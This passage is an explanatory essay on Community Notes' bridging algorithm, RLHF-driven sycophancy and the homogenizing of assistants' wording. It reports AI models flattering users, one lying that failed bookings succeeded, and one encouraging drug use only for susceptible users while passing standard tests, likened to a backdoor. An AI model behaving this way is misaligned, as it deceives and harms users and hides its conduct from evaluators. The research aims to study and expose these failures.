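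The model estimates raters' viewpoints from the pattern of their ratings alone. *AI Fact-Checking in the Wild* (Li and Bakker, 2026) reports that these estimates align closely with political left and right.

Suppose a post claims that the council has secretly sold the playing field at Mill Lane. One note replies, "More scaremongering from the Save Mill Lane crowd. Nothing has been sold." Another says, "The council's property register, updated on 3 May, still lists the playing field." Let μ be 0.4, let every rater have average leniency (iᵤ = 0), and let fᵤ be +1 in the merge camp and −1 in the keep camp. The merge camp rates both notes helpful, while the keep camp approves only of the one about the register. These values fit the ratings exactly:

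| Note | iₙ | fₙ | Merge camp's rating | Keep camp's rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Scaremongering" | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.4 + 0.1 + 0.5 = 1 | 0.4 + 0.1 − 0.5 = 0 |
| Property register | 0.6 | 0 | 0.4 + 0.6 + 0 = 1 | 0.4 + 0.6 + 0 = 1 |

The factor term accounts for the merge camp's praise of the first note, so that note's intercept stays at 0.1 and X doesn't show it. The register note has support that viewpoint can't explain, so its intercept is 0.6, which is above the threshold for X to show it.

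More votes from the merge camp would not get the first note approved. If 90 merge raters and 10 keep raters had judged it, 90 per cent would have found it helpful, which is above the 84 per cent that Twitter's earlier rule required. But the same two values would still fit every rating, so the intercept would stay at 0.1.

The outcome is similar if the keep camp never rates the note at all. The merge camp's ratings then require only that iₙ and fₙ add up to 0.6, which many pairs of values satisfy. The fitting procedure chooses the pair with the smallest total penalty, and it penalises intercepts five times as heavily as factors (0.15iₙ² against 0.03fₙ²). That pair is again iₙ = 0.1 and fₙ = 0.5. A note therefore needs approval from the other side, not just an absence of objections.

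### Few notes, and late ones

Notes change what readers believe and share. In a survey experiment by Wojcik and colleagues at Twitter, notes chosen by the model made people about 26 per cent less likely to agree with the substance of a misleading post, with no significant difference between Democrats and Republicans. When Twitter randomly showed or hid notes, users who saw a note were 25 to 34 per cent less likely to like or repost the post it was attached to.

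More recent studies of real posts had similar results. *Community-Driven API and AI Writer Design for Openly Scaling Community Notes* (Miller, Baxter and colleagues, 2026) cites one in which reposts fell by 46 per cent after a note appeared, and another in which notes reduced the spread of misleading posts by 62 per cent on average. However, *Community Notes are Vulnerable to Rater Bias and Manipulation* (Truong, Wu and colleagues, 2025) describes the evidence as mixed, especially for the first hours after a post appears and for posts by influential users.

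*Community Notes Across Platforms* (Arora, Aouidef and Goel, 2026) cites a median delay of 18.1 hours between a post and its note, and an average half-life for reposts of 6.25 hours. If reposting kept halving at that rate, about 87 per cent of reposts would come before the note. By this rough calculation, a note that cut the remaining reposts by 46 per cent would prevent only about 6 per cent of the total. The benefit would be much larger for a post that got its note within an hour.

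Most notes never appear. Truong and colleagues report that X had published 8.3 per cent of the notes submitted by January 2025, and that the share fell from 13.1 per cent in March 2024 to 8.2 per cent in May 2025. Meta, whose version uses the same core algorithm, publishes about 6 per cent. Many of the unpublished notes may be poor or unnecessary, but Truong and colleagues also cite an analysis in which 74 per cent of misleading posts with an accurate note never displayed it.

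Many of these notes remain unpublished because too few people have rated them, so not all of them are evidence that the two sides disagree. According to Miller and colleagues, 54 per cent of the notes still waiting for a verdict have fewer than ten ratings, the effective minimum for publication. Volunteers may also leave when their notes go unpublished. The share of authors still active six months after their first note fell from 63 per cent in early 2023 to 44 per cent in late 2024.

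Arora and colleagues suggest reusing notes when a claim reappears. They took 340 claims that had received notes on X and found 140 of them repeated on Bluesky, in 916 posts. Nearly half of those posts appeared after the note was available, so readers could have seen the correction immediately. But when their software matched notes to new posts, only 73 per cent of the matches were right. In one typical mistake, it attached a note about a celebrity's apology to a post saying that "that guy" was only sorry because he got caught, although nothing in the post identified him.

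### Notes written to win approval

In September 2025 X began letting AI programs propose notes. Miller and colleagues, who work on Community Notes at the company, report that the number of notes shown each day had grown by 86 per cent a year later. In June 2026 their own program, the Community Writer, wrote 41 per cent of proposed notes and 52 per cent of those X showed. Human volunteers' ratings still determine which notes appear. Of the posts with a published note, 42 per cent had notes proposed only by AI and 30 per cent only by people, so AI and people each seem to reach posts that the other misses.

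Li and Bakker, at MIT, ran an independent test in which they compared 1,614 notes written by their own program with 1,332 human notes on the same posts. X published 13 per cent of the AI notes and 18 per cent of the human ones. The AI notes were at a disadvantage, though. X offers a post to AI writers only after enough users have asked for a note, so the AI notes usually arrived later and got fewer ratings, and the penalty in the model keeps a note's intercept near zero when it has few ratings.

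To make a fairer comparison, Li and Bakker recalculated the scores using only people who had rated every note on a given post. The AI notes then scored slightly higher, 0.21 against 0.18. Raters on the left, in the centre and on the right all rated them higher on average, although the advantage shrank towards the political extremes, especially on the right. Raters tended to find the AI notes more neutral in language and better sourced.

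The effect on the range of subjects that notes cover is less clear. The Community Writer uses a version of the Grok model that the company trained on what people had found helpful. It discards drafts that seem unlikely to win approval and deletes notes that get poor early ratings, sometimes after three ratings. Approval across opposing groups has thus become a learned reward signal, as engagement did for feeds.

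X also gives AI writers a larger daily quota if more of their notes succeed, up to 500 notes a day. This saves volunteers from rating notes that are unlikely to succeed, and the Community Writer used only 22 per cent of all ratings. But it also gives developers a reason to avoid posts on which raters are likely to disagree. A program designed to avoid such posts would correct the date of the council meeting but write nothing about the dispute over the roof. Miller and colleagues don't report whether AI writers avoid divisive posts.

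### Claims that neither camp wants

Bridging may also hide conflict that a town needs to have. Responding to Ovadya's original proposal, Clyde (2022), in *Algorithmic Systems Designed to Reduce Polarization Could Hurt Democracy, Not Help It*, fears that a system built to maximise bridging would treat disagreement as a defect, softening some views and silencing others. He asks whether climate campaigners should tone down alarming news to suit such a system. Like Mouffe, he thinks democracies have to live with disagreements they never resolve.

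Ovadya and Thorburn reply that they want to improve conflict, not remove it. They add that every feed already directs people's attention, and that engagement ranking never faced this much scrutiny before companies adopted it. That is a good answer to the objection that bridging is interference, but it doesn't show that diverse approval separates productive conflict from unproductive conflict. If the merge camp likes both its best argument about teachers' pay and the sneer about free childcare, and the keep camp likes neither, the model gives both posts the same low score.

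The model can also reject notes that help only a small group. Suppose the parents of disabled children make up 5 of 100 raters. They find a note about the upstairs classrooms helpful, but the other 95, from both camps, do not. The average rating is 0.05, so with μ at 0.4 the intercept is about −0.35, and the note counts as unhelpful. The 2022 model had only one dimension of viewpoint, which would represent the town's main quarrel. Wojcik and colleagues tried a second dimension but left it out because it barely improved the predictions. To remove careless or hostile raters, they also excluded those whose early ratings matched the provisional verdict less than two-thirds of the time. The same rule could exclude a parent who regularly disagreed with both camps.

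Conversely, Ovadya and Thorburn acknowledge that people on the left and right may share a prejudice against a minority, which a bridging system would then promote. They suggest limiting the kinds of bridging a system encourages and letting representative citizens' assemblies help decide where to use bridging. Both proposals need someone outside the algorithm to judge which agreements are worth having.

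Blandness is a more obvious risk. The photograph of children planting a hedge would score highly under diverse approval, as would a video of a cat. Ovadya and Thorburn accept this and propose combining diverse approval with signals that favour more substantial posts. Community Notes mostly avoids the problem because a note has to be about a particular post. The method is therefore better suited to choosing corrections than to ranking a whole feed, where popular posts need not be about anything the town must decide.

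### Campaigns against a note

Requiring approval from both sides helps prevent a crowd from publishing a bad note, but also gives it some power to block a good one. Columbia Journalism Review's *As tech companies further embrace community notes* describes an account called Shadow of Ezra that asked its more than 160,000 Telegram subscribers to rate a note unhelpful. The note had earned helpful status within about three hours and lost it after about a day. Reporters found at least twenty similar appeals by this channel and another. The timing suggests the appeal worked, although the note might have lost its status anyway as more people rated it.

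Truong and colleagues tested this weakness by running X's published code on simulated notes and raters. A small minority of raters could keep helpful notes from appearing by deliberately marking them down. Even when all the simulated raters were honest, the algorithm left more than 40 per cent of the helpful notes unpublished under realistic conditions. It made very few errors when every rater judged every note, which suggests that a shortage of ratings is part of the problem.

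The simulation depends on assumptions about how people rate, so its percentages may not apply to X. Some suppression is also deliberate, because Wojcik and colleagues set the penalties to avoid publishing poor notes, even though this means missing some good ones. Ovadya and Thorburn point out that manipulation is not unique to bridging, since fake accounts already distort engagement rankings. Outsiders could find this weakness because X publishes the code and ratings for Community Notes.

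### Approving of the same words

Both camps approve of the register note about the playing field. In Taylor's terms, this could be mere convergence, since each rater judged the note separately and the model detected their agreement much as a market researcher would.

Once the note is published under the post, a resident who knows how X selects notes can also infer that people in the other camp accepted it. The two camps can then treat the council's ownership of the field as settled and argue about what it should do with the land. This resembles the traveller's remark about the heat. Polis can do the same for opinions by showing participants a map of where the groups agree. Both effects depend on people understanding how the note or map was produced. A resident who thinks X's staff decided on the note learns nothing from it about her neighbours.

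The common ground may also be narrow. Wojcik and colleagues asked people whether a post was accurate and, separately, whether they agreed with its main claim. Notes reduced agreement with the claim but did not significantly change whether people called the post accurate. The researchers suspect that some readers accept the correction but still feel that the post expresses a larger truth. A resident might accept that the council still owns the playing field and still think the post was right about the council. She and her neighbours would then agree on the fact but not on what the post meant.

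Joint approval is even weaker evidence when the statement is about values. Ovadya and Thorburn acknowledge that diverse approval requires only a positive response, which people may give despite substantive disagreement. If 95 per cent of each camp voted for the statement "Every child in this town deserves the same start", the camps would still disagree about what that start requires. If the council took the vote as support for its plan, it would repeat the misunderstanding over "consultation".

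Suppose someone then proposes a more specific statement, "The same start means that rich and poor children go to school together." The keep camp agrees and the merge camp doesn't, so a bridging rule ranks the statement lower. Yet this statement shows what the town is arguing about, and both camps understand it because "the same start" means the same to both. Polis at least lets the organisers see it, because it reports where groups divide as well as where they agree. A feed that ranked posts only by joint approval would show residents the slogan but leave out the dispute over what it requires.

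## How assistants learn from feedback to agree with their users

A resident who has heard that the council sold the playing field can ask an assistant instead of waiting for volunteers to approve a Community Note. Nobody else will see the question or the answer. Developers train assistants to give replies that people rate highly, so approval shapes this answer too. Community Notes checks whether the people who approve a note usually disagree with one another, but nobody checks this for the people who rate assistants' replies.

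The main worry about this training is sycophancy, an assistant's tendency to put agreeing with or flattering the user ahead of accuracy. It can arise even when most raters are trying to reward good answers.

### From comparisons to a score

The usual method is reinforcement learning from human feedback, which *Ethics and Persuasion in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lodoen and Orchard, 2025) divides into three steps. People judge a model's answers, engineers train a reward model to predict those judgements, and they train the assistant to produce answers that the reward model scores highly. The reward model stands in for the raters, who could not judge every answer produced during training.

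Raters may mark one answer as good or bad, or write comments, but often they choose between two answers to the same question. Suppose the woman opposite Mill Lane School writes that the council is obviously closing it to give a developer the field. Answer *a* tells her she is right to be suspicious. Answer *b* tells her that the council's stated reason is the cost of the roof, and that its register still lists the field as council property. The reward model gives each answer a score *r*, which engineers fit so that

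P(*a* preferred to *b*) = σ(*r*(*a*) − *r*(*b*))

where σ(*t*) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᵗ) turns any number into a probability. Equal scores give a probability of 0.5. If 60 raters in 100 prefer *a*, the gap between the scores is ln(0.6/0.4) = 0.405.

Training then raises the assistant's average score, minus a penalty for moving away from the starting model. The penalty is β times the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one set of probabilities has moved from another. The best possible trade-off has a simple form. If π₀ gives the starting model's probabilities and π the trained assistant's, then

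π(*a*)/π(*b*) = [π₀(*a*)/π₀(*b*)] × e^((*r*(*a*) − *r*(*b*))/β)

If the two answers were equally likely at the start and β = 1, the assistant would give the agreeable answer 1.5 times as often as the other, which matches the raters' split. With β = 0.1, dividing by β raises 1.5 to the tenth power (e^4.05), so the assistant would give the agreeable answer about 58 times as often, although 40 per cent of raters preferred the other.

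The example assumes that the reward model has learned the split exactly, that no other reward is involved, and that training reaches the optimum, which real algorithms only approximate. The result also depends on how often the model gave each answer before training. If it had only these two answers and gave *a* 1% of the time, training would raise that to about 37%. The value of β is meaningful only relative to the scale of the rewards, so 58 to 1 is not an estimate for any actual product.

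### When training makes agreement more common

The raters in the example preferred the agreeable answer. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) shows more generally that training makes an assistant endorse false beliefs more often when answers that agree with the user are over-represented among high-reward answers. Under light training, agreement increases if these answers receive higher rewards on average than corrections.

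Under heavy training, a few exceptional answers can matter more than the average. Suppose the starting model agrees with the woman half the time. Every correction scores 1. Of the agreeing answers, nine in ten score 0, and one in ten is unusually charming and scores 2. Corrections therefore score higher on average, at 1 against 0.2. With β = 1, agreement falls from 50 to 38 per cent. With heavier training, at β = 0.1, it rises to almost 100 per cent, and nearly all the agreeing answers are the charming kind.

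This kind of training changes how often a model gives answers it could already give, so a model that almost never endorsed a falsehood has some protection. Shapira and colleagues say that such near-certainty effectively removes the problem. That depends on how strongly the developer trains the model. If training favours a false answer by 58 to 1, a model that gave that answer one time in a thousand would end up giving it about one time in eighteen.

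In their computational experiments, reward models commonly scored agreement higher than disagreement, and the direction of this gap predicted whether sycophancy rose or fell. They derive the smallest penalty on agreement that keeps sycophancy from rising above its starting level, but someone must first identify which beliefs are false. A developer could do this for the claim that the council has sold the field, but not for the claim that closing the school betrays "the same start".

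*Via Negativa for AI Alignment* (2026) takes the more pessimistic view that sycophancy is built into training on preferences and that no amount of preference data can remove it. The first claim is sound as far as the formula goes, because a choice between two answers doesn't show whether the chosen one was better or just more agreeable. A million more raters would only confirm the 60:40 split. But besides collecting more comparisons, developers can penalise agreement or add a separate reward for accuracy.

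### What a rating records

Ratings differ from engagement in who gives them and when.

| Signal | Who gives it | When | Reasons recorded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Engagement with a feed | Users, mostly without intending to rate anything | While scrolling | None, unless someone reads the replies |
| Comparison of answers | Mainly paid raters following instructions | During training | None, unless raters also write comments |
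| Thumbs up or down | Users who choose to click | After reading an answer | None |

Paid raters usually judge whether an answer is helpful, honest and harmless, so their choices are closer to stated preferences than clicks are. They also don't know the user. According to figures that Lodoen and Orchard cite, half of OpenAI's raters were Filipino or Bangladeshi. A rater in Manila can tell whether an answer about Mill Lane is clear and polite but may have no way of knowing what the council's register contains.

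Raters often disagree. Lodoen and Orchard report that raters for OpenAI's GPT-3 agreed 76 per cent of the time and Anthropic's raters 63 per cent, both in the early years of the method. Two people choosing at random would agree half the time. The comparison also doesn't record why raters chose as they did, so a rater who chooses *b* because it mentions the register leaves the same record as one who chooses it because it is shorter.

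### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o, one of the models behind ChatGPT, on 24 April 2025 and withdrew it within days because it flattered users. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), it also validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. The company saw that something was wrong by Sunday 27 April and changed the model's standing instructions late that night. On Monday it began restoring the earlier version, which took about 24 hours.

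OpenAI said in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, published on 29 April, that it had focused too much on short-term feedback. In a longer report on 2 May, it added that the GPT‑4o update had combined several changes, including a new reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI believed that together they had weakened the primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

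A small change in weights can have this effect. Suppose the primary signal scores the answer about the register 0.3 higher than the agreeable answer, and users' thumbs ratings score it 0.4 lower. If the primary signal has 80 per cent of the weight, the register answer leads by 0.24 − 0.08 = 0.16, and with β = 0.1 the assistant is about 5 times as likely to give it as the agreeable answer. At equal weights, the agreeable answer leads by 0.05, and the assistant is about 1.6 times as likely to give that one.

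Before OpenAI released the update, its standard evaluations looked good, and a small group of users who tried the new model seemed to like it. Some expert testers said that the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy and released the model because of the users' response. That response was a poor safeguard against sycophancy because user approval had also helped to train the model. If people enjoy flattery, a flattering model does well in both training and testing.

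OpenAI called its explanation an early assessment and published no measurements, so outsiders can't tell how much the thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings contributed. But the company had little reason to invent an account in which user ratings probably made its own widely used assistant more sycophantic. OpenAI promised to add tests for sycophancy and to let behaviour problems block a release, even when users' ratings were good.

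### Learning to please particular users

A few months before the update, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, had used simulations to test how far training on users' ratings could change a model's behaviour. They trained a small model, Llama-3-8B-Instruct, on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from simulated users played by other language models. The model learned to agree strongly with users whose political questions revealed their opinions, however extreme those opinions were. It also learned to say that a booking had succeeded when the booking tool had failed, because users couldn't see the error and marked down answers that mentioned it.

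The researchers then set up conversations resembling therapy in which as few as 2 per cent of users gave good ratings to replies that encouraged harmful behaviour, such as drug use. The model learned to recognise these users from their background descriptions and encourage their harmful behaviour, while giving everyone else appropriate advice. Standard tests of sycophancy and toxicity showed no difference between this model and the original.

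The remedies worked only in part. Mixing in safety data did little, even when it made up three-quarters of the training examples. Removing conversations that another model judged harmful helped in some settings, but in the booking task the model stopped lying about bookings only to begin steering users away from making them, for example by remarking on the weather at their destination.

All the ratings in these experiments came from simulated users, which the researchers instructed to reward bad behaviour. The results therefore show what such training can do if susceptible users exist, but not how many there are. They also point to an advantage of paid raters. The assistant usually knows nothing about them, so it can learn only what pleases raters in general.

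### Return visits and advertising

In *What we're optimizing ChatGPT for* (2025), OpenAI said it cared less about time spent or clicks than about whether people had done what they came for. It also said that it had changed how it used feedback, and that it paid attention to whether people returned daily, weekly or monthly. In *Our approach to advertising and expanding access to ChatGPT* (2026), the company wrote, "We do not optimize for time spent in ChatGPT."

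Return visits are a form of engagement, and they have the ambiguity that Kleinberg and colleagues found in engagement generally. The woman may come back because the assistant explained the council's budget well or because it took her side. OpenAI doesn't say that it trains its models to increase return visits, which would go further than tracking them. But when it tests a new version on a small group of users, it looks at their patterns of use as well as their ratings, so choosing between versions could favour an agreeable assistant, just as it could favour a feed that changes its users.

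Advertising makes return visits more valuable. On 9 February, OpenAI began testing advertisements with US adults who used ChatGPT free or on its cheapest subscription (OpenAI, 2026). By October, ChatGPT was reaching 1.2 billion people a week, according to OpenAI's *Building advertising for the way people use AI* (2026). Osmundson (2026) reports in *OpenAI Details How ChatGPT's LLM Ad Stack Selects And Serves Ads* that a language model interprets what a user wants over several turns of conversation and runs auctions for the advertising space. In most campaigns, advertisers pay by the click or aim for a result such as a sale, according to Digiday's *Six thousand brands later, ChatGPT ads still have a conversion problem* (2026).

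OpenAI says advertisements do not influence answers, and it ruled them out near political subjects during the test. In *OpenAI's New Business Model*, the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights asks how users could trust a model trained to earn advertising revenue. This is not evidence that OpenAI trains ChatGPT this way. But the company has an incentive to please users even if advertisers never influence answers, because more conversations provide more places for advertisements. Subscriptions also reward return visits. At an industry event in October, an OpenAI executive said the company would protect users' trust even at the expense of revenue. Digiday's *OpenAI would like to remind marketers* compares this with earlier promises by Facebook and Google, which did not hold up.

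### Being told that you were right

People increasingly ask ChatGPT for advice, where agreement is most tempting. Rijo (2026) reports in *ChatGPT work requests fall to 32.2% as writing loses its top spot* that advice has overtaken writing among consumer requests. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) studied what assistants tell people about their conflicts, and how that advice affects them, in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*.

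The researchers first gave eleven models 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a dispute and ask whether they were in the wrong. The forum had judged the poster to be in the wrong in every case, but the models took the poster's side in 51 per cent of cases on average. The Decoder describes one of the study's examples, in which someone had hung rubbish on a tree in a park without bins. The most popular human answer was that visitors should take their rubbish home. GPT-4o called the poster's intention to clean up "commendable" and the lack of bins unfortunate.

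The widely quoted result that models affirm users 49 per cent more often than people do is harder to interpret. Cheng and colleagues picked only Reddit posts that the forum's users had condemned, so the human rate for those posts was zero and a percentage increase over it can't be calculated. Choosing such posts also makes any judge who sometimes disagrees with the forum's users look lenient. The researchers checked their result against judgements by other people, which reduces this concern.

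Three experiments with 2,405 Americans then tested the effects of sycophantic replies. In the first two, participants imagined themselves in a dispute that Reddit had judged against them and read a reply that either took their side or didn't. In the third, they discussed a real conflict of their own with a version of GPT-4o for eight turns. The table shows how much sycophantic replies changed participants' answers on seven-point scales, compared with replies that disapproved.

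| Experiment | Participants | Belief that they were right | Willingness to make amends |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imagined dispute, warm or neutral style | 804 | +2.04 | −1.45 |
| Imagined dispute, reply labelled as human or AI | 801 | +1.53 | −1.03 |
| Live chat about a real dispute | 800 | +1.04 | −0.49 |

Neither a friendly tone nor telling people that the reply came from an AI changed these two effects. Participants rated the sycophantic replies 9 to 15 per cent higher in quality, and those who received them from an AI in the first and third experiments were 13 per cent more inclined to use it again for similar questions. Many called the sycophantic model "objective" or "fair". If ordinary users respond in the same way, thumbs-up ratings and return visits would both reward the behaviour that made people less willing to apologise.

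Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) explain in the preprint that they instructed one version of the live model to treat the user's actions as "reasonable, justified, and morally acceptable" and the other to treat them as the opposite. The comparison therefore cannot separate the effect of flattery from the effect of condemnation. The researchers had no neutral version, partly because people often took neutral replies as approval. In the live chats nobody knew who had been at fault, so some participants may have been right not to apologise. The study also measured only what people intended immediately afterwards and did not check whether they later made peace.

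### Agreement that remembers

OpenAI reported on 2 May that users' stored memories sometimes made sycophancy worse, although it had no evidence that memory increased sycophancy broadly. If other people's ratings teach an assistant to agree with the opinions users reveal in conversation, memory can worsen sycophancy by supplying those opinions before the user states them.

Suppose a father who wants to keep Mill Lane school open and a mother who wants it merged both ask an assistant, "Is it fair to close Mill Lane?" The wording favours neither side, but the assistant could infer each parent's view from months of stored conversations. A sycophantic assistant would tell him that closing the school breaks a promise to the town's children, and tell her that the town already breaks that promise by running a half-empty school. Each parent would get a better-worded version of their own view and might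 mistake it for an outside opinion.

An auditor who asked the same question from a new account might get a balanced answer and find nothing wrong. Williams and colleagues compare this kind of personalisation to a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that only particular cues trigger. Researchers could test for it by asking the question with the father's history, with the mother's and with none. Readers who didn't know which history was used would then mark whether each answer included the strongest objection to that user's view. Switching memory off for randomly chosen users would show whether any difference in the answers affected what users believed.

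Memory could also help an assistant challenge a user's views. An assistant that had stored the father's views could use them to find an argument for merging the schools that he hadn't considered. Whether it does so depends on what the developer rewards.

### Claims that meet no objection

When the woman tells her neighbours that the council wants the field for a developer, she makes validity claims that any of them can contest. If she tells five neighbours, and each independently has a 30 per cent chance of objecting, the probability that at least one objects is 1 − 0.7⁵, or 83 per cent. If an assistant has already agreed with her and she tells only one neighbour, the probability drops to 30 per cent.

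The town also loses when a resident makes her claim only in a private chat, where she can grow more confident in it without anyone in the town knowing she holds it. If she made it publicly, a neighbour who objected would learn what worried her, and the council could respond. Even the bad-tempered feed shows her that other people disagree. Cheng and colleagues found that sycophantic replies were less likely to mention the other person in a dispute or consider that person's point of view. If assistants treat public disputes in the same way, a resident could become more confident in her own case and less able to explain her opponents' case.

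That is an inference from private quarrels to political ones, and nobody in the experiments went on to argue in public. Friends also agree with us too easily, and people complained to them in private long before assistants existed. But a friend in the town may have heard the other side, and can pass the complaint on to someone else. Much depends on whether people talk to the assistant instead of their neighbours or before talking to them. A shy resident who tries out her argument on an assistant may speak at a meeting where she would otherwise have stayed silent.

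### Assistants that disagree

Assistants can also raise objections that people would not otherwise have heard. Cheng and colleagues examined the letters that participants wrote to the other person in their dispute. Of those who had read a disapproving reply, 75 per cent apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50 per cent of those who had read a sycophantic one. Cheng and colleagues also cite an experiment by Costello, Pennycook and Rand, published in *Science* in 2024, in which dialogues with an AI durably reduced people's belief in conspiracy theories. Private conversation with a machine can therefore weaken a false belief as well as strengthen one. The woman at Mill Lane may even find it easier to accept a correction about the register when no neighbour is there to see her change her mind.

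These results show that models can correct people, but not how often an assistant trained on ratings will do so without special instructions. The commercial obstacle to building an assistant that corrects its users may be smaller than it looks. In the live chats, the disapproving model sided against everyone who used it, yet participants rated its answers only modestly lower than the flattering model's. An assistant that disagreed only when it had good reason to might lose fewer users than the disapproving model would.

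In those chats, one version of GPT-4o had instructions to tell every user they were right, and the other to tell every user they were wrong. Neither gave people what the town needs from an assistant. The woman needs to know what the register contains, what a new roof would cost and why some of her neighbours think a merger would be fairer to their children. Raters who have never heard of Mill Lane can reward an answer for seeming to cover these points, but can't easily tell whether it has left out the neighbours' best argument.

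## Whether assistants make meanings uniform or pull them apart

Raters who have never heard of Mill Lane help train assistants that people in every other town also use. If an assistant explains "the same start" the same way to everyone, residents may come to understand the phrase alike, or at least to use the same words for it. But if it explains the phrase differently to each resident, the phrase may acquire several meanings without anyone noticing. Researchers have measured the uniformity of assistants' wording far more thoroughly than any effect on what people mean.

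### Twenty-five models and one river

Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Hivemind*, tested how varied assistants' answers are when a request has no single right answer. They gathered about 26,000 such requests from real conversations with a chatbot, chose 100, and gave each one to 25 models 50 times per model. They then measured how similar the answers' embeddings were. Random pairs of answers scored between 0.1 and 0.2. When one model answered the same request repeatedly, the average similarity exceeded 0.8 in 79 per cent of cases. Answers from different models to the same request had average similarities between 0.71 and 0.82.

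Some answers matched word for word. Two Qwen models, which may share much of their training, produced the same motto for a web page about wealth and success. More surprisingly, DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4o, which come from rival companies, both used the phrase "Elevate your iPhone with our" to advertise a set of phone cases.

The best-known example is a request for a metaphor about time. Jiang and colleagues saw two main groups of answers, one comparing time to a river and the other to a weaver. In *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) re-examined 2,150 of the original project's answers, using a language model to label what each one compared time to. Rivers appeared in 90.2 per cent and weaving in 3.3 per cent. The answers were even more concentrated than the description of two groups suggests, but they also included dozens of rare comparisons.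 Time was also among the least varied of the twelve topics that Schaeffer and colleagues tested on newer models, which makes it an unusually favourable example for showing uniformity.

Schaeffer and colleagues also objected to using random pairs as the comparison. Two answers to the same request share a subject, a language and usually a length, so they will score much higher than random pairs even if their ideas differ. Jiang and colleagues describe the random pairs as only a guide to the scale. For a stricter comparison, Schaeffer and colleagues used answers to the same request that expressed different ideas, such as time as a river and time as a thief. The typical similarity was about 0.7, and 20 to 32 per cent of pairs exceeded 0.8, depending on how the researchers sorted the ideas. In the original study, 61.2 per cent of same-request pairs exceeded 0.8, even with a setting intended to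 increase variety. That is still two to three times the share in the stricter comparison, so some of the uniformity remains.

Neither study has a usable set of human answers, so nobody knows how much of this uniformity is peculiar to machines. People have compared time to a river since Heraclitus, and most might still do so if asked. Schaeffer and colleagues collected answers from online workers but did not use them, because they suspected that language models had written most of them.

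### Raters' taste for the familiar

A model trained only to predict text already favours common phrases, and feedback can strengthen this tendency. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) summarises work by Zhang and colleagues (2025), who found that raters tend to prefer answers that are more probable under the original model, even when the alternatives are equally correct, a preference called typicality bias.

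The reward formula for training assistants shows what a small bias of this kind can do. Suppose a model is four times as likely to compare time to a river as to a thief, and raters think the two equally good except that they like what is familiar. Let their bonus for familiarity be *t* times the logarithm of an answer's original probability, and let β again be the penalty for moving away from the original model. At the optimum, training changes a ratio of *R* to 1 into

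*R*^(1 + *t*/β) to 1

If *t* equals β, the ratio of 4 to 1 becomes 16 to 1, and the river's share of the two answers rises from 80 to 94 per cent. A more accurate reward model wouldn't prevent this, because the raters do have the preference.

Other studies compare models at different stages of training. According to *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction* (2026), one found that models trained on human feedback gave less varied answers than models trained only on sample answers. Another, by Liu, traced the loss of variety to preference training. After that training, a model's repeated answers all had the same meaning for 40 to 79 per cent of the questions in TruthfulQA, which tests whether models repeat common misconceptions. A model should give everybody the same answer about a fact, such as who owns the playing field at Mill Lane, but uniform answers are a loss when the question is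 what a school owes its pupils.

Training text also contributes. *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction* reports that Hamilton and Mimno traced a stock story pattern, involving the name Elias and a lighthouse, to 3,053 stories that one model's developer used after initial training. But training on sample answers doesn't always reduce variety. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* found that it can leave a model more varied than the text it should imitate, depending on the model and the data. Feedback is therefore the better-supported explanation for a general loss of variety, while training text can explain particular habits.

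Reward models may narrow the range of answers further where people disagree. Jiang and colleagues collected 31,250 human judgements, 25 for each answer or pair of answers. Reward models tracked the average human rating less well when raters disagreed or when the answers were of similar quality. If people like two answers equally but the reward model scores one higher, training will favour that one even though people don't prefer it.

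Users can recover some of the variety. One method, described in *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), is to ask for several answers with a probability for each. *No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026) found that this worked about as well as asking for every possible answer, or slightly worse. When Schaeffer and colleagues told models to write as a poet who avoids clichés, the most common idea's share fell from 48 per cent to about 35 per cent of the answers that could be sorted by idea, but the number of different ideas did not reliably rise. A resident who wants more views on Mill Lane can therefore ask for them, but she first has to suspect that the original answer left some out.

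### How assistants' wording reaches people

People also let assistants finish their sentences. Agarwal, Naaman and Vashistha (2024), in *AI Suggestions Homogenize Writing Toward Western Styles and Diminish Cultural Nuances*, recruited 60 Indians and 58 Americans to write in English about a favourite food, a public figure and a festival, and to email a boss asking for two weeks' leave. Whenever they paused, a randomly chosen group saw suggestions from GPT-4o in grey, which they could accept with one key.

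The suggestions made both Indian and American participants more productive, but helped the Americans more. The suggestions also made the Indians' writing more like the Americans', both in subject matter, such as which foods people chose, and in style. With suggestions, Indian participants described their own food and festivals from a Western point of view.

The groups were small (24 Indians wrote without suggestions and 36 with them), and the experiment doesn't show whether the Indian participants kept writing this way afterwards. It also can't separate the effects of training on text from those of training on raters' feedback, since GPT-4o had both. The large amount of Western text is a plausible cause, but raters' tastes could have contributed.

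*Technohybridism* (Liapis and Panagopoulos, 2026) brings together related findings. In an experiment by Doshi and Hauser, readers rated stories more highly when the writers got ideas from an AI, but those stories were more alike. If the same is true of letters to the council, an assistant could help each resident write a better letter but leave the councillors with fewer different points to consider.

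Liapis and Panagopoulos also cite estimates that assistants were used to write or edit at least 13.5 per cent of biomedical abstracts from 2024 and, by late that year, about 14 per cent of the text of United Nations press releases. These figures don't show that people's own language has changed, because an author can paste in a sentence and forget it. Speech is better evidence, and in a preprint, Yakura and colleagues found that words characteristic of language models had become more frequent in unscripted speech since the release of ChatGPT. They compared the observed frequencies with an estimate of what they would have been without ChatGPT, and showed in experiments that people adopt a chatbot's words after brief exposure to them.

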